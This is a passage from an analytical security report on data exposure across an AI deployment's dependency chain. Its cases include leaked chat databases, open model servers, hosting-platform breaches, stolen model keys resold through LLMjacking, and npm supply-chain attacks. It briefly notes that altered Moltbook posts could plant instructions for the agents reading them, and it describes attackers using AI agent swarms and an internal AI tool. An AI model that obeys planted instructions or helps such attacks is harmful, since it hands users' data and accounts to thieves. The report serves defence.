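The provider's own pipelines are the exception. If an attacker used one to put harmful code on the provider's servers, short retention would again limit the theft, and the provider's duties to protect data and report breaches would apply. A provider could also make promises about how it publishes the software that customers install, for example to publish attestations, require approval from a person with a physical device, and tell customers quickly about a bad release. Such promises would address a risk that retention terms leave out, but customers would need evidence that the provider kept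 them. LiteLLM's malicious release appeared to follow the rule then in force, because one engineer's account started it and another's approved it, so an auditor who sampled that release for a second person's approval would have found one.

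## Cloud storage, hosting platforms and stolen keys

Thieves can get data without tampering with software. Some find it in a database that anyone on the internet can open, and others break into a hosting company that stores its customers' passwords.

### Where the copies are

Marlow's support assistant stores text in several places outside the model provider's systems. The application and the gateway keep prompt logs, which programmers read when an answer goes wrong. A vector database, a store of text searchable by meaning, holds Marlow's returns policy and past replies so that the application can add relevant passages to a prompt. It usually stores the original passages next to their embeddings, so a thief who copies the database can read them.

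Customers' photographs of broken chairs go into buckets, which are large file stores rented from a cloud company. Backups copy all of this and are often kept longer than the originals. If Marlow deletes a customer's record today, last month's backup still contains it. Monitoring tools, which record errors and slow requests, may send whole prompts to another vendor. Marlow has good reasons for most of these copies, but the model provider's retention terms don't cover any of them.

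Companies usually expose such stores by mistake. Someone marks a bucket as public, so anyone with its address can read it. Someone shares a folder through a link that anyone can use, and the link gives access to much more than that folder. Or someone connects a service to the internet even though it requires no password, perhaps because its designers expected it to run on a private network.

Wiz reported in 2023 that Microsoft's AI researchers had shared training data on GitHub through a link that opened an entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords and internal messages. In January 2025 Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, some with users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek is a provider, so a no-retention promise would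 have reduced the damage if the company had made and kept one.

### Chat & Ask AI and Moltbook

Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its maker claims more than 50 million users. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a security researcher called Harry found that he could read the app's database. By his count, it held 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and he analysed a sample of a million messages. Some users had asked the app how to kill themselves.

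The app's developer, Codeway, stored the chats in Firebase, a Google service that holds data for apps, with access rules that were too loose. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that Codeway fixed all its apps within hours of hearing from Harry. He also scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same fault in 103. Malwarebytes doesn't explain how he chose the 200, so this is not a rate for apps in general, but the mistake is common.

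Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had deleted every prompt immediately, all 300 million messages would still have been in Codeway's database. Chat & Ask AI customers who read the model companies' privacy terms would have learned nothing about the copy that leaked.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar fault. Its founder said he had not written a line of its code and had left the work to AI. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers browsing the site found within minutes that they could read and change its whole database. The site's web pages contained a database key. That is normal for Supabase, the product Moltbook used, provided the owner switches on rules limiting what each visitor may see, but Moltbook's owner had not switched them on. Moltbook finished the repairs about three hours after Wiz first made contact.

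The database held 1.5 million tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys, so a mistake at Moltbook could have led to charges on people's OpenAI accounts. The ability to change posts was also dangerous, because a stranger could have added instructions for the agents that read them.

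Researchers found and reported both databases. Whether anyone else had found them first is not publicly known.

### How many AI services are open

Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that the number of publicly reachable AI-related systems rose 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI*). An AI-generated summary of that article, ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), gives the totals as about 164,000 at the start and nearly 268,000 at the end. By comparison, exposure of industrial control systems rose 4% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*).

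Systems that are reachable over the internet, such as online banks, are not necessarily open. The more worrying figure in ClawBeat's summary is that about 77,000 of nearly 114,000 n8n systems on the internet were running versions with critical flaws. Because n8n automates work across different services, it tends to hold credentials for them.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which means the web server requires a login before it responds. The other 98% are not necessarily all open, because some may check passwords in another way.

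Rapid7, another security company, has better evidence because it looked for signs of actual visitors. It examined servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same machine, but it has no login, so anyone can use it once its owner opens it to the internet. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Rapid7 found traces of outsiders on 4,209 of 7,675 open servers, or 54.8%.

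The traces were models that outsiders had apparently loaded or created. On 1,817 servers, for example, someone had fetched a model from a bare IP address. The method misses outsiders who only query the existing models, since queries add nothing to the list of models. But many of the traces were labels that look like they were left by scanners, and some of those visitors may have done no harm.

Attackers also find new servers quickly. Vectoral, which sells fraud detection, put 14 decoy model servers online in late October. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that the first malicious request arrived within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Most visitors seem to have been cataloguing the servers. Roughly three quarters of the requests were for inventory, such as which models and versions a server had, and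 only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to write something.

If Marlow left a model open on its own server, a stranger could use up some of Marlow's computing time. An open gateway is much worse because of the keys it holds. Microsoft's Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe attackers who broke into exposed LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's decoys attracted the same kinds of attack, on tool servers as well as gateways.

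### The October attacks on developer platforms

A hosting platform that loses its customers' keys can hurt thousands of companies at once, while an open server mainly hurts its owner and the owner's users. In October 2026 this happened repeatedly to hosting platforms. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, list nine platforms that disclosed incidents that month, including some that host applications, some that run models, and some that make tools for programmers.

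| Platform | Date (October 2026) | What the company has said about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 | Stolen credentials |
| Andromeda | 9 | Part of an "industry-wide attack" |
| Zeabur | 14 | Stolen credentials |
| Lightning AI | 15 | Stolen credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 | A "legacy system" |
| Railway | 20 | A flaw in its build system |
| Warp | 23 | Possibly a vendor it depended on |
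| CommandCode | 28 | No route given, only a suspected motive |
| Northflank | 30 | Nothing |

Read and McCarthy, who work for Wiz, soon added NVIDIA's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* that companies disclosed twenty more related incidents between the original list and 23 November. The twenty probably include those three.

All of these explanations come from the victims. Railway's is the best established, because the company reconstructed the attacker's requests from its logs. Three companies state firmly that credentials were stolen, but they don't explain how. Warp only suggests a cause, and OpenCode gives little detail about what went wrong.

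Wiz found no single flaw or shared supplier that connects the attacks. The attackers all wanted stored keys for AI models, and their methods were partly similar. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents attacking at once. One tool for such attacks is ARTEX, an open-source program with hundreds of modified copies. McCarthy and Ramati warn that unrelated groups use it, so signs of ARTEX at two companies don't show that the same attacker hit both. These groups aren't especially careful, since many ARTEX users left its control page open to the internet, which was the default.

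### Why they wanted environment variables

A hosting platform starts its customers' applications and has to give each one its passwords and keys, usually as environment variables. It therefore stores these for every customer and must be able to decrypt them at any time without anyone's approval. Encryption protects the variables from someone who steals a disk, but not from someone who takes over the system that decrypts them.

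Railway's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on a machine where Railway built several customers' software, with barriers between the builds. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, the attacker used a previously unknown flaw to get partly through a barrier and read one of Railway's credentials. Railway had meant that credential only for finishing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it. The attacker used that system to read the records of other builds, including some customers' variables, and then obtained a copy of Railway's source code.

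An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, six and a half hours after the break-in. Railway repaired the flaw, replaced the credential that evening and reopened its build service. But the attacker still had the source code and, according to Railway, used AI agents to search it for other ways in. By the time Railway removed the attacker at 09:24 the next morning, the attacker had decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000 of them.

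Railway's first public notice, Cooper's *Security Disclosure* (2026), came out about eleven hours after that. It advised every customer to replace every stored key.

Northflank likewise told its customers to assume someone had decrypted all their variables. It later said users had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026).

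Zeabur had already lost customers' keys and database passwords in August. It admitted then that it had managed internal credentials poorly and had not separated customers well enough, as 孫 (2026) reports in *Zeabur宣布將停止營運*. The October intruder got in less than seven weeks later and exposed 321,810 accounts, according to Lojo (2026) in *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts*. Three days after this second break-in, Zeabur's founder announced that the service would close by the end of the year. Read and McCarthy attribute the closure to the attack, but the founder also mentioned slowing growth and the burden of running the platform.

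The variables contain many kinds of secret, and most take some work to profit from. A thief with a database password must be able to reach the database and then find a buyer for its contents. A key for an AI model is easier to profit from because it works from almost anywhere and has a ready market.

Railway believes its attacker wanted to sell such keys for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenCode and CommandCode suspect the same purpose. The companies have better evidence of what the attackers looked for than of why, and a reseller may not care what its customers do with the models.

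### What happened to one stolen key

Wiz tracked two companies' keys stolen in one of the platform breaches. Each company had previously used its key mainly from the platform's own servers, so the new traffic was easy to distinguish afterwards. The first company, which Read and McCarthy call Case A, had a key that gave access to models on Amazon Bedrock.

| When | What the thief did | Calls |
|---|---|---|
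| Within 30 minutes of the reported theft | Tested the key, along with keys from other organisations | 1 |
| The following days | Checked that the key still worked | 14 to 120 a day |
| Four days after the first test | Tried one model after another through dozens of addresses | One per model |
| A few hours later | Looked up the account's usage limits | Not given |
| The next thirty hours | Ran models in bulk until someone disabled the key | About 800,000 |

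In the first test, the thief tried Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. The thief never got Fable to work but had no trouble with the other models. About 90% of the bulk calls succeeded, an average of more than seven a second for thirty hours. Amazon limits how fast an account may call a model, but this key allowed requests to any region, so the thief spread the calls over many regions and hit the limits only about 6% of the time.

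Other thieves test keys in much the same way. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes two unrelated scripts that test lists of Amazon credentials and record which ones can run models.

In Case A, the thief made fewer than 500 calls in the first four days, so a company that replaced its key in that time would have lost almost nothing. Relying on such a delay would be unwise, because another thief could start making bulk calls immediately. After the malicious release of LiteLLM 1.107.0 on 21 October, someone was trying stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours.

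### What stolen model access costs

Security researchers call this kind of fraud LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Mandiant, its incident-response business, handled this year. Individual victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and for some the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thief. The passage quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) doesn't give an average, but companies tend to call in Mandiant when the damage is serious, so the typical loss is probably much smaller. After the OpenCode breach, individual users reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars. All these figures are charges, and the victims may not have paid them in full.

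The thieves and the sellers are often different people. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, describes services called LLM Mixers, which collect stolen access from several sources and resell it by subscription. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google concludes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys.

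One thief who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and ran up a bill of nearly $1 million for the victim. That is almost $2 per call, far more than a short answer to a customer would cost, so the buyers were probably using the models for long tasks.

Google owns Wiz, so these figures and Case A are not independent evidence, although they come from different investigations. The companies' own reports of stolen keys are consistent with both.

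### When the thief wants the data

A thief who runs models on Marlow's account with a stolen key costs Marlow money but learns nothing about its customers unless the key also opens stored prompts or files. Marlow can disable the key, dispute the bill and carry on, but it can't recall a customer database once someone has copied it.

A theft of the second kind took place that same October through Qubole, a data-processing service. Customers had given Qubole's Amazon account access to their own accounts so that it could work on their data. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) found in *Trusted by Default* that someone used Qubole's credentials to enter several customers' accounts between 14 and 26 October. The intruder downloaded files from whatever buckets the access allowed, sometimes entire buckets, and collected more passwords.

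In most of the accounts that Wiz examined, only the intruder used Qubole's access that month, so most of the victims probably no longer needed the connection. The connection required an extra identifier meant to prevent misuse, and the intruder supplied it correctly every time.

Many victims may never know what they lost, because Amazon's ordinary management logs record that someone entered the account and listed the buckets, but not which files the person read. Amazon logs file reads only if the customer has already turned on additional logging.

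The same break-in can lead to both kinds of theft. The variables at Zeabur included database passwords as well as AI keys. After the Railway attack, someone allegedly used keys stored there to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency, although that claim rests on a social-media post. A company that replaces only its AI keys after a break-in at its host may stop the large bills but leave its customer records exposed.

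### What a model provider can do, and what it can't see

A provider can do more about stolen keys than a reader of its data policy would expect. It knows when each request arrives, from which address and for which model, so it can watch for sudden changes without reading anyone's prompts. Case A's traffic, for example, moved from a hosting platform to a home internet connection and then rose from about a hundred calls a day to hundreds of thousands. The provider can also see activity across its customers' accounts. Amazon could have seen one thief test several organisations' keys within a minute, while Case A could see only one odd request to its own account.

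A provider can also let customers limit the damage in advance by setting a daily spending cap, beyond which it refuses further requests. If Marlow normally spends $50 a day and sets a cap of $200, a thief can't run up a bill of $100,000. But once the thief has used up the $200, Marlow's own assistant stops working until the next day or until somebody raises the cap.

Key scopes limit what each key can do, for example by allowing it to use only one model and blocking access to stored files. If the key in Case A had been limited to one region, the thief would have hit Amazon's rate limits much sooner. But a thief who steals an administrator's credential may be able to change both the cap and the scopes.

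An AI provider's fastest remedy for stolen keys is to revoke them in bulk. During the October attack on Railway, the company notified AI providers so that they could revoke keys immediately, without waiting for the owners of up to 100,000 workspaces to read an email. Customers whose applications stop without warning will be annoyed, but most would probably prefer that to paying for usage on a stolen key.

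The early stages of a theft are much harder for a provider to catch. One short request from a new address could come from an engineer working at home. Markovic describes a group that kept its test requests small to avoid triggering the victims' alerts. The provider also can't tell where a customer stores its keys or whether the host has been careless with them. It may not learn of a break-in until the host does.

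A model provider cannot see a customer's log store, vector database or backups unless it also runs them. Amazon runs both models and storage, and its systems handled the intruder's requests in the Qubole case, but those requests carried valid credentials and used permissions that the customers had granted.

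## People who hold access

People hold many of the credentials in a dependency chain, and deceiving one of those people can be easier than finding a flaw in software. How much an attacker gains depends on what that person's access allows.

| Who | What their access allows | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Package maintainers | Putting code into every application that installs the package | Trusting an impostor |
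| Release engineers | Changing what a pipeline builds, signs and publishes | Leaving a key valid, or relaxing a rule under pressure |
| The deployer's staff | Reading customer records and connecting new tools to company accounts | Granting an application too much access |
| Vendors' employees | Reading data from many customers at once | Falling for a phishing message |
| Contractors | Whatever the company opened up for the job | Keeping the access after the job ends |

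At Marlow, a support worker can read one customer's record at a time, while the database engineer could copy them all. The maintainer of a package that Marlow uses has probably never heard of the company, but could copy every customer's record there and at thousands of other companies. LiteLLM had two release-engineering failures in 2026. It left a leaked master key valid, and it later relaxed its approval rule to release fixes more often.

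### The approach to the axios maintainer

JavaScript applications use a package called axios to send web requests. Developers download it millions of times a day, according to the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, so anyone who can publish a new version can reach a large part of the industry.

In mid-March 2026, someone posing as a company's founder contacted Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces his account of what happened. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's identity. They invited Saayman to a real Slack workspace with the company's branding and channels full of LinkedIn posts. It also had what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's team and of other open-source maintainers.

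They then scheduled a video meeting on Microsoft Teams, which several people seemed to attend. During the meeting Saayman saw a notice that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which gave the attackers remote control of his machine.

The Hacker News (2026) attributes the campaign to UNC1069, a North Korean hacking group, and reports that the group approached other maintainers in the same way without success. A campaign like this can succeed even if many attempts fail. The programmer Willison (2026) admits in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* that he often has to install meeting software at the last moment and clicks "yes" as quickly as possible to avoid being late.

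### Three hours on npm

Saayman used two-factor login on nearly all his accounts, according to VentureBeat. This didn't stop the attackers, because they controlled a computer where he had already logged in. They took over his browser sessions and used them to publish.

The attackers first published a harmless package called plain-crypto-js from a separate account. Scanners are less likely to flag a package with some history than a brand-new one. About eighteen hours later, at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, they published axios 1.14.1, which required a new, harmful version of plain-crypto-js. About 40 minutes after that, they did the same with version 0.30.4, from an older line of axios that many projects still use.

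Anyone who installed either version also got plain-crypto-js, whose install script put a remote-control program on the machine. The script then replaced itself with a clean file, so a developer who inspected the folder afterwards would have found nothing odd.

The security firm Socket's scanner flagged the package within six minutes, according to the blog monkfrom.earth, while Saayman's timeline dates the first outside detections to around 01:00. Users began reporting the problem on the project's page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another axios contributor noticed the deletions, warned people and contacted npm. The registry removed both versions at 03:15, more than two hours after the first detections.

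The project normally published its 1.x versions through a build pipeline with trusted publishing, but npm still accepted uploads from the maintainer's account, so the attackers could bypass the pipeline. Security companies installed the compromised package too, and Datadog Security Labs, which analysed the attack, disclosed that it had affected several components Datadog maintains. It also judged the attack unrelated to TeamPCP's attack, which had hit LiteLLM a week earlier.

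### OpenAI's signing certificate

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that on 31 March an automated workflow used to release its Mac applications downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1, the malicious version. The workflow had access to the certificate with which OpenAI signs ChatGPT Desktop, its Atlas browser and its Codex programming tools. Macs use this certificate to confirm that an application comes from OpenAI. The workflow also had access to the material for notarisation, in which Apple checks an application and approves it for distribution.

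Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) points out that an attacker with both could have made a counterfeit ChatGPT that a Mac would accept as genuine. The attacker would still have had to persuade people to download it, but the program could then have copied everything they typed before any of it reached OpenAI. Zero data retention on OpenAI's servers would not have prevented that.

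OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, mainly because of when the harmful code ran relative to when the workflow loaded the certificate. It still treated the certificate as stolen, replaced it, arranged for new software signed with the old one to fail notarisation, and told every Mac user to update by 8 May. It found no evidence that anyone had reached user data or altered its software. These are OpenAI's own findings, though it hired an outside forensics firm to help.

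OpenAI names a misconfiguration in this workflow as the root cause, and Saayman's mistake doesn't explain why the malicious version got in. The workflow identified the code it ran by a movable label instead of an exact version, and it had no release delay, a rule against installing versions that have only just come out. npm removed the malicious versions within three hours, so a one-day delay would have been enough to keep them out.

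OpenAI then began introducing release delays and other controls across the company. In May, before OpenAI had finished, attackers published malicious releases of TanStack, another set of npm packages. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that two employees' computers, which did not yet have the new controls, installed one of these releases. The attackers used the employees' access to enter some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and stole a limited amount of credential material. Those repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's applications on several platforms, so Mac users had to update again.

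OpenAI installs packages from npm, as Marlow does, and in both incidents it was exposed in the same way as any other customer of the registry. Its resources helped it respond, but it knew the remedy in April and still had unprotected laptops in May, which is a realistic guide to how long such a change takes in a large company.

The TanStack attack also shows how easy it is to leave a key valid. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, detected the activity on 11 May and quickly replaced many of its GitHub tokens. It missed one, for a workflow it had believed was unaffected, and the attackers used that token to get into Grafana's repositories. Five days later they demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

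### A text message at Mixpanel

A vendor's employee can access the data of customers they have never met. Mixpanel analysed visits to OpenAI's developer website, and hackers stole that data in November 2025 in an attack that began with phishing by text message. Mixpanel detected the attack on 8 November, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that the hackers used a message to get into some of the company's internal systems and exported a set of customer data.

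Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, 17 days after detecting the campaign, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. In December, OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, such as people who had submitted help-centre tickets.

No prompts or keys leaked, so the direct harm was small. But attackers can use the leaked names, email addresses, approximate locations and organisation numbers in their next deception, as OpenAI warned. A message with a developer's name and the right organisation number is more convincing than a generic one, and that developer may have access to a company's whole AI account.

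OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise its security requirements for all vendors. Unlike its customers, a provider has that power over its vendors, though in this case OpenAI used it only after the theft.

### "Allow All" at Vercel

Vercel hosts web applications and stores their environment variables. In April 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had read some of these variables. The attack had begun at a company that Vercel had no contract with.

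Context.ai offered a standalone workspace where AI agents could make presentations and documents. To let the agents work in other applications, users could connect their accounts through OAuth, a system that gives one application access to another without sharing the password. The application receives a token that it can use until someone cancels it. According to Context.ai, at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All", and Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access.

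Malware had infected Context.ai around February, according to the security firm Trend Micro. In March Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems, shut those systems down and informed one customer. It realised only in April, using information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the connection to take over the employee's Google account and then the employee's Vercel account, reached Vercel's internal systems, and decrypted variables belonging to a limited number of customers. Vercel lets customers mark variables as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading the values back. Customers had to choose this setting themselves, and the variables the attacker got did not have it. Vercel closed the incident in October, six months later.

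A review of Vercel's suppliers would probably have missed Context.ai, because the purchasing department hadn't bought it, but a list of the applications connected to employees' Google accounts would have included it.

### Binance and the job interview

The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, shows how several people's access can add up. One of Binance's internal AI tools was involved, though the theft wasn't an attack on an AI deployment.

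*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes from Binance's report. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, which hold customers' funds, clicked a search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.

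In September, someone posing as a project director saw from a second engineer's profile that he worked at Binance and contacted him through a genuine job-hunting site. Someone posing as a personnel manager interviewed him and shared a social-media account with personal photos and videos to win his trust. At the end of another interview, he had to download an assignment, which he did on his work computer. The code in it ran as he set it up, and his security software did not detect it.

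On 20 October the attackers used his computer and the internal AI tool to get into the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. The first engineer's computer held a token for installing new software on the wallet system. Nine days later the attackers used that token from the third engineer's computer and began moving money. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes and made the last transfer almost four hours after the first. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this. Binance says it is repaying its customers.

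Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the novelty lay in the victim's AI, and that the rest of the attack used familiar methods and needed no AI. He calls the theft the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. LiteLLM's attacker had also got in through that company's own agent tool earlier that month, so whether the theft was the first depends on what counts as large.

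Segal is probably right about where the danger lay. Binance has not explained what the tool did, and an ordinary maintenance program with access to several engineers' computers might have been just as useful to the attackers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which is consistent with that reading. When a company gives an internal assistant access to staff computers, the model's terms of use matter less than who can give the assistant commands and what it is allowed to access.

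### What phishing training achieves

Companies usually respond to such cases with training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested the common kinds on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees in four of the groups who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page, while those in the fifth saw only an error message.

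On average across the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, or about 12% of the time instead of 14%. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy, and training made almost no difference for that email.

By the end, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once. The hospital's mandatory annual course did not help either, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

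One reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The experiment counted clicks, which don't always lead to break-ins. It also used mass emails, so it provides little evidence about the kind of personal attention Saayman received.

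Other field studies also found that the benefit is small at best. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), by Lain and colleagues, found that voluntary training after a click did not help. In the trained group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, against 647 in the group without training. Their follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small improvement. But Ho and colleagues note that in that study, emails warning of consequences for further clicks worked as well as the training, so being reminded may matter more than what the training teaches.

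### Logins that survive a mistake

A phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key, protects an account even if the employee doesn't recognize a fake login page. When someone logs in, the browser gives the key the website's actual address, and the key's response works only for that address. If an employee types a password into a fake page, the thief still can't log in without the key.

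The evidence for this is the mechanism and companies' experience rather than a trial like the one in San Diego. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported in 2022 that three employees had entered their passwords on a fake page after receiving text messages. The attackers could not get in because Cloudflare required physical keys. This is one company's account, and Cloudflare sells login security, but the attack is similar enough to the one on Mixpanel to be relevant.

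Security keys would have done less in the other cases. The axios attackers took over sessions Saayman had already logged in to, and the token from Context.ai worked without a login. Hardware-backed approval covers some of this gap by requiring the physical key again at each dangerous step, such as publishing a release. An axios contributor cited by monkfrom.earth thinks only this would have stopped the malicious release. This is one person's opinion, but it follows from how the attackers worked. They controlled Saayman's computer remotely and could not touch a device on his desk.

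This kind of approval protects releases only while the rule requiring it is in place, and the attacker at LiteLLM had a token that could have removed the rule. A maintainer whose computer is compromised might also touch the key to approve what looks like an ordinary release. Even so, a control that makes an attacker wait for the right moment is more useful than a reduction of 17 clicks in 1,000.

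### Whether "human error" is the right name

What gets called human error is often bad system design, even though someone did something unwise in each of these cases. If more than half of a workforce clicks on a bad link within eight months, the company should plan for such clicks as it plans for broken laptops.

The cases mostly support the objection. Vercel's settings let one employee give an outside application access to a work account. OpenAI's workflow accepted a package version within hours of its release. Binance had a token on an engineer's computer that could be used to change its wallet system. According to OpenSourceMalware, in early 2026 npm did not ask users to confirm their password before changing an account's email address or creating new tokens, so an intruder with a stolen session could easily keep their access.

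The same article recounts a July 2025 attack on "is", a small npm package. An attacker who had taken over a former maintainer's account told the current maintainer, Jordan Harband, that npm had removed the account by mistake. Harband was annoyed that npm would do this without telling anyone, and restored the account. He broke no rule, and no security software would have detected anything wrong, because he used his own access for a purpose he thought legitimate.

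But people also design the systems, and they sometimes weaken them knowingly, as LiteLLM did with its approval rule. People are tempted to weaken any strict control that slows them down. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Muncaster quotes, says developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting work. Calling the problem "design" doesn't remove that disruption, but it does give the decision to the managers who can budget for it.

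Segal's advice fits this view. He doubts that anyone can teach engineers to recognise a fake employer, because real interviews also involve downloading and running unfamiliar code. He recommends running such code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. His company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so he has no obvious commercial reason to recommend a free alternative.

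He also points out that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

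## How much of the risk the provider controls

Attackers have taken data or credentials at every link of the chain, and a stricter provider policy would have prevented only some of those thefts. But the number of thefts doesn't show how much of the total risk comes from the provider, because a link that rarely fails may expose far more than one that fails every year.

### The chance that some link fails

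Suppose five links can each expose Marlow's data, and let pᵢ be the chance that link number i does so in a given year. If the links are independent, a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that they all hold is then the product of their separate chances of holding, and the chance of at least one exposure is:

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for all the links. The percentages in the second column below are made up to show how the formula behaves.

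| Link | Yearly chance of exposure | Total chance if this link never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1% | 9.7% |
| Packages | 3% | 7.8% |
| Build pipeline | 1% | 9.7% |
| Hosting | 2% | 8.7% |
| People | 4% | 6.8% |

The chance that all five links hold is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96, or about 89.4%, so the total chance of exposure is about 10.6%. A flawless provider would lower that only to 9.7%. If Marlow instead halved the chance of failure at each of the other four links, the total would fall to 5.9%.

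On these figures, the claim that provider policy largely settles data security looks badly wrong. But this result depends on the provider's risk being only 1%. If it were 10%, the total risk would be 18.7%, and eliminating the provider's risk would nearly halve that total.

### Weighing failures by their cost

The expected loss from a link is the chance that it fails multiplied by the damage when it does. Suppose a breach at the provider does 100 units of damage and a breach anywhere else does 10. The expected loss from the provider is 1% of 100, or 1.0. The other four links have chances of failure that add up to 10%, so their combined expected loss is also 1.0. The provider then accounts for half the total expected loss but only about a tenth of the failures.

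The ratio of 100 to 10 makes sense for society, because a provider holds text from many customers. It makes less sense for Marlow, which loses only its own share. The provider has the customer details that Marlow put into prompts, but a malicious package inside the application could copy the whole customer database. If Marlow lost 10 units in a provider breach and 100 in any other breach, the provider would account for about 1% of Marlow's expected loss.

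Suppose again that a breach causes a loss of 100 at the provider and 10 elsewhere, and that the provider reduces its figure to 10 by no longer storing prompts. The expected loss falls by 45%, from 2.0 to 1.1, while the chance of exposure stays at 10.6%. A buyer comparing expected losses would probably call this policy the best measure available, even though it would seem useless to someone looking only at the chance of a breach.

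### What the model leaves out

Links in the dependency chain often fail together. Credentials stolen through one malicious package often helped attackers compromise the next, and Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) reports that other groups were still using the stolen tokens to break in weeks later.

Suppose hosting in the example fails only when a package failure in the same year causes it to. The total chance of failure falls from 10.6% to 8.7% because the two failures now overlap, but years with both failures are worse. Fixing the packages also becomes more valuable, because it would prevent the hosting failures too and lower the total to 5.9%.

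A single key can also give access to several parts of the dependency chain. The LiteLLM gateway stores provider keys, and Wiz found it in more than a third of the cloud environments it monitors. Stored prompts can contain further keys. At the model host Together AI, an outsider used a leaked credential to download samples of prompts and then tested the secrets in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

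For the same reason, a provider's policy can reduce losses from breaches that begin elsewhere. Suppose 4 of the 10 units lost in each breach outside the provider come from old files that a thief downloads from the provider with a stolen key. If the provider deleted those files promptly, the expected loss from the other four links would fall from 1.0 to 0.6. The total, including the smaller loss from a breach at the provider itself, would fall from 2.0 to 0.7.

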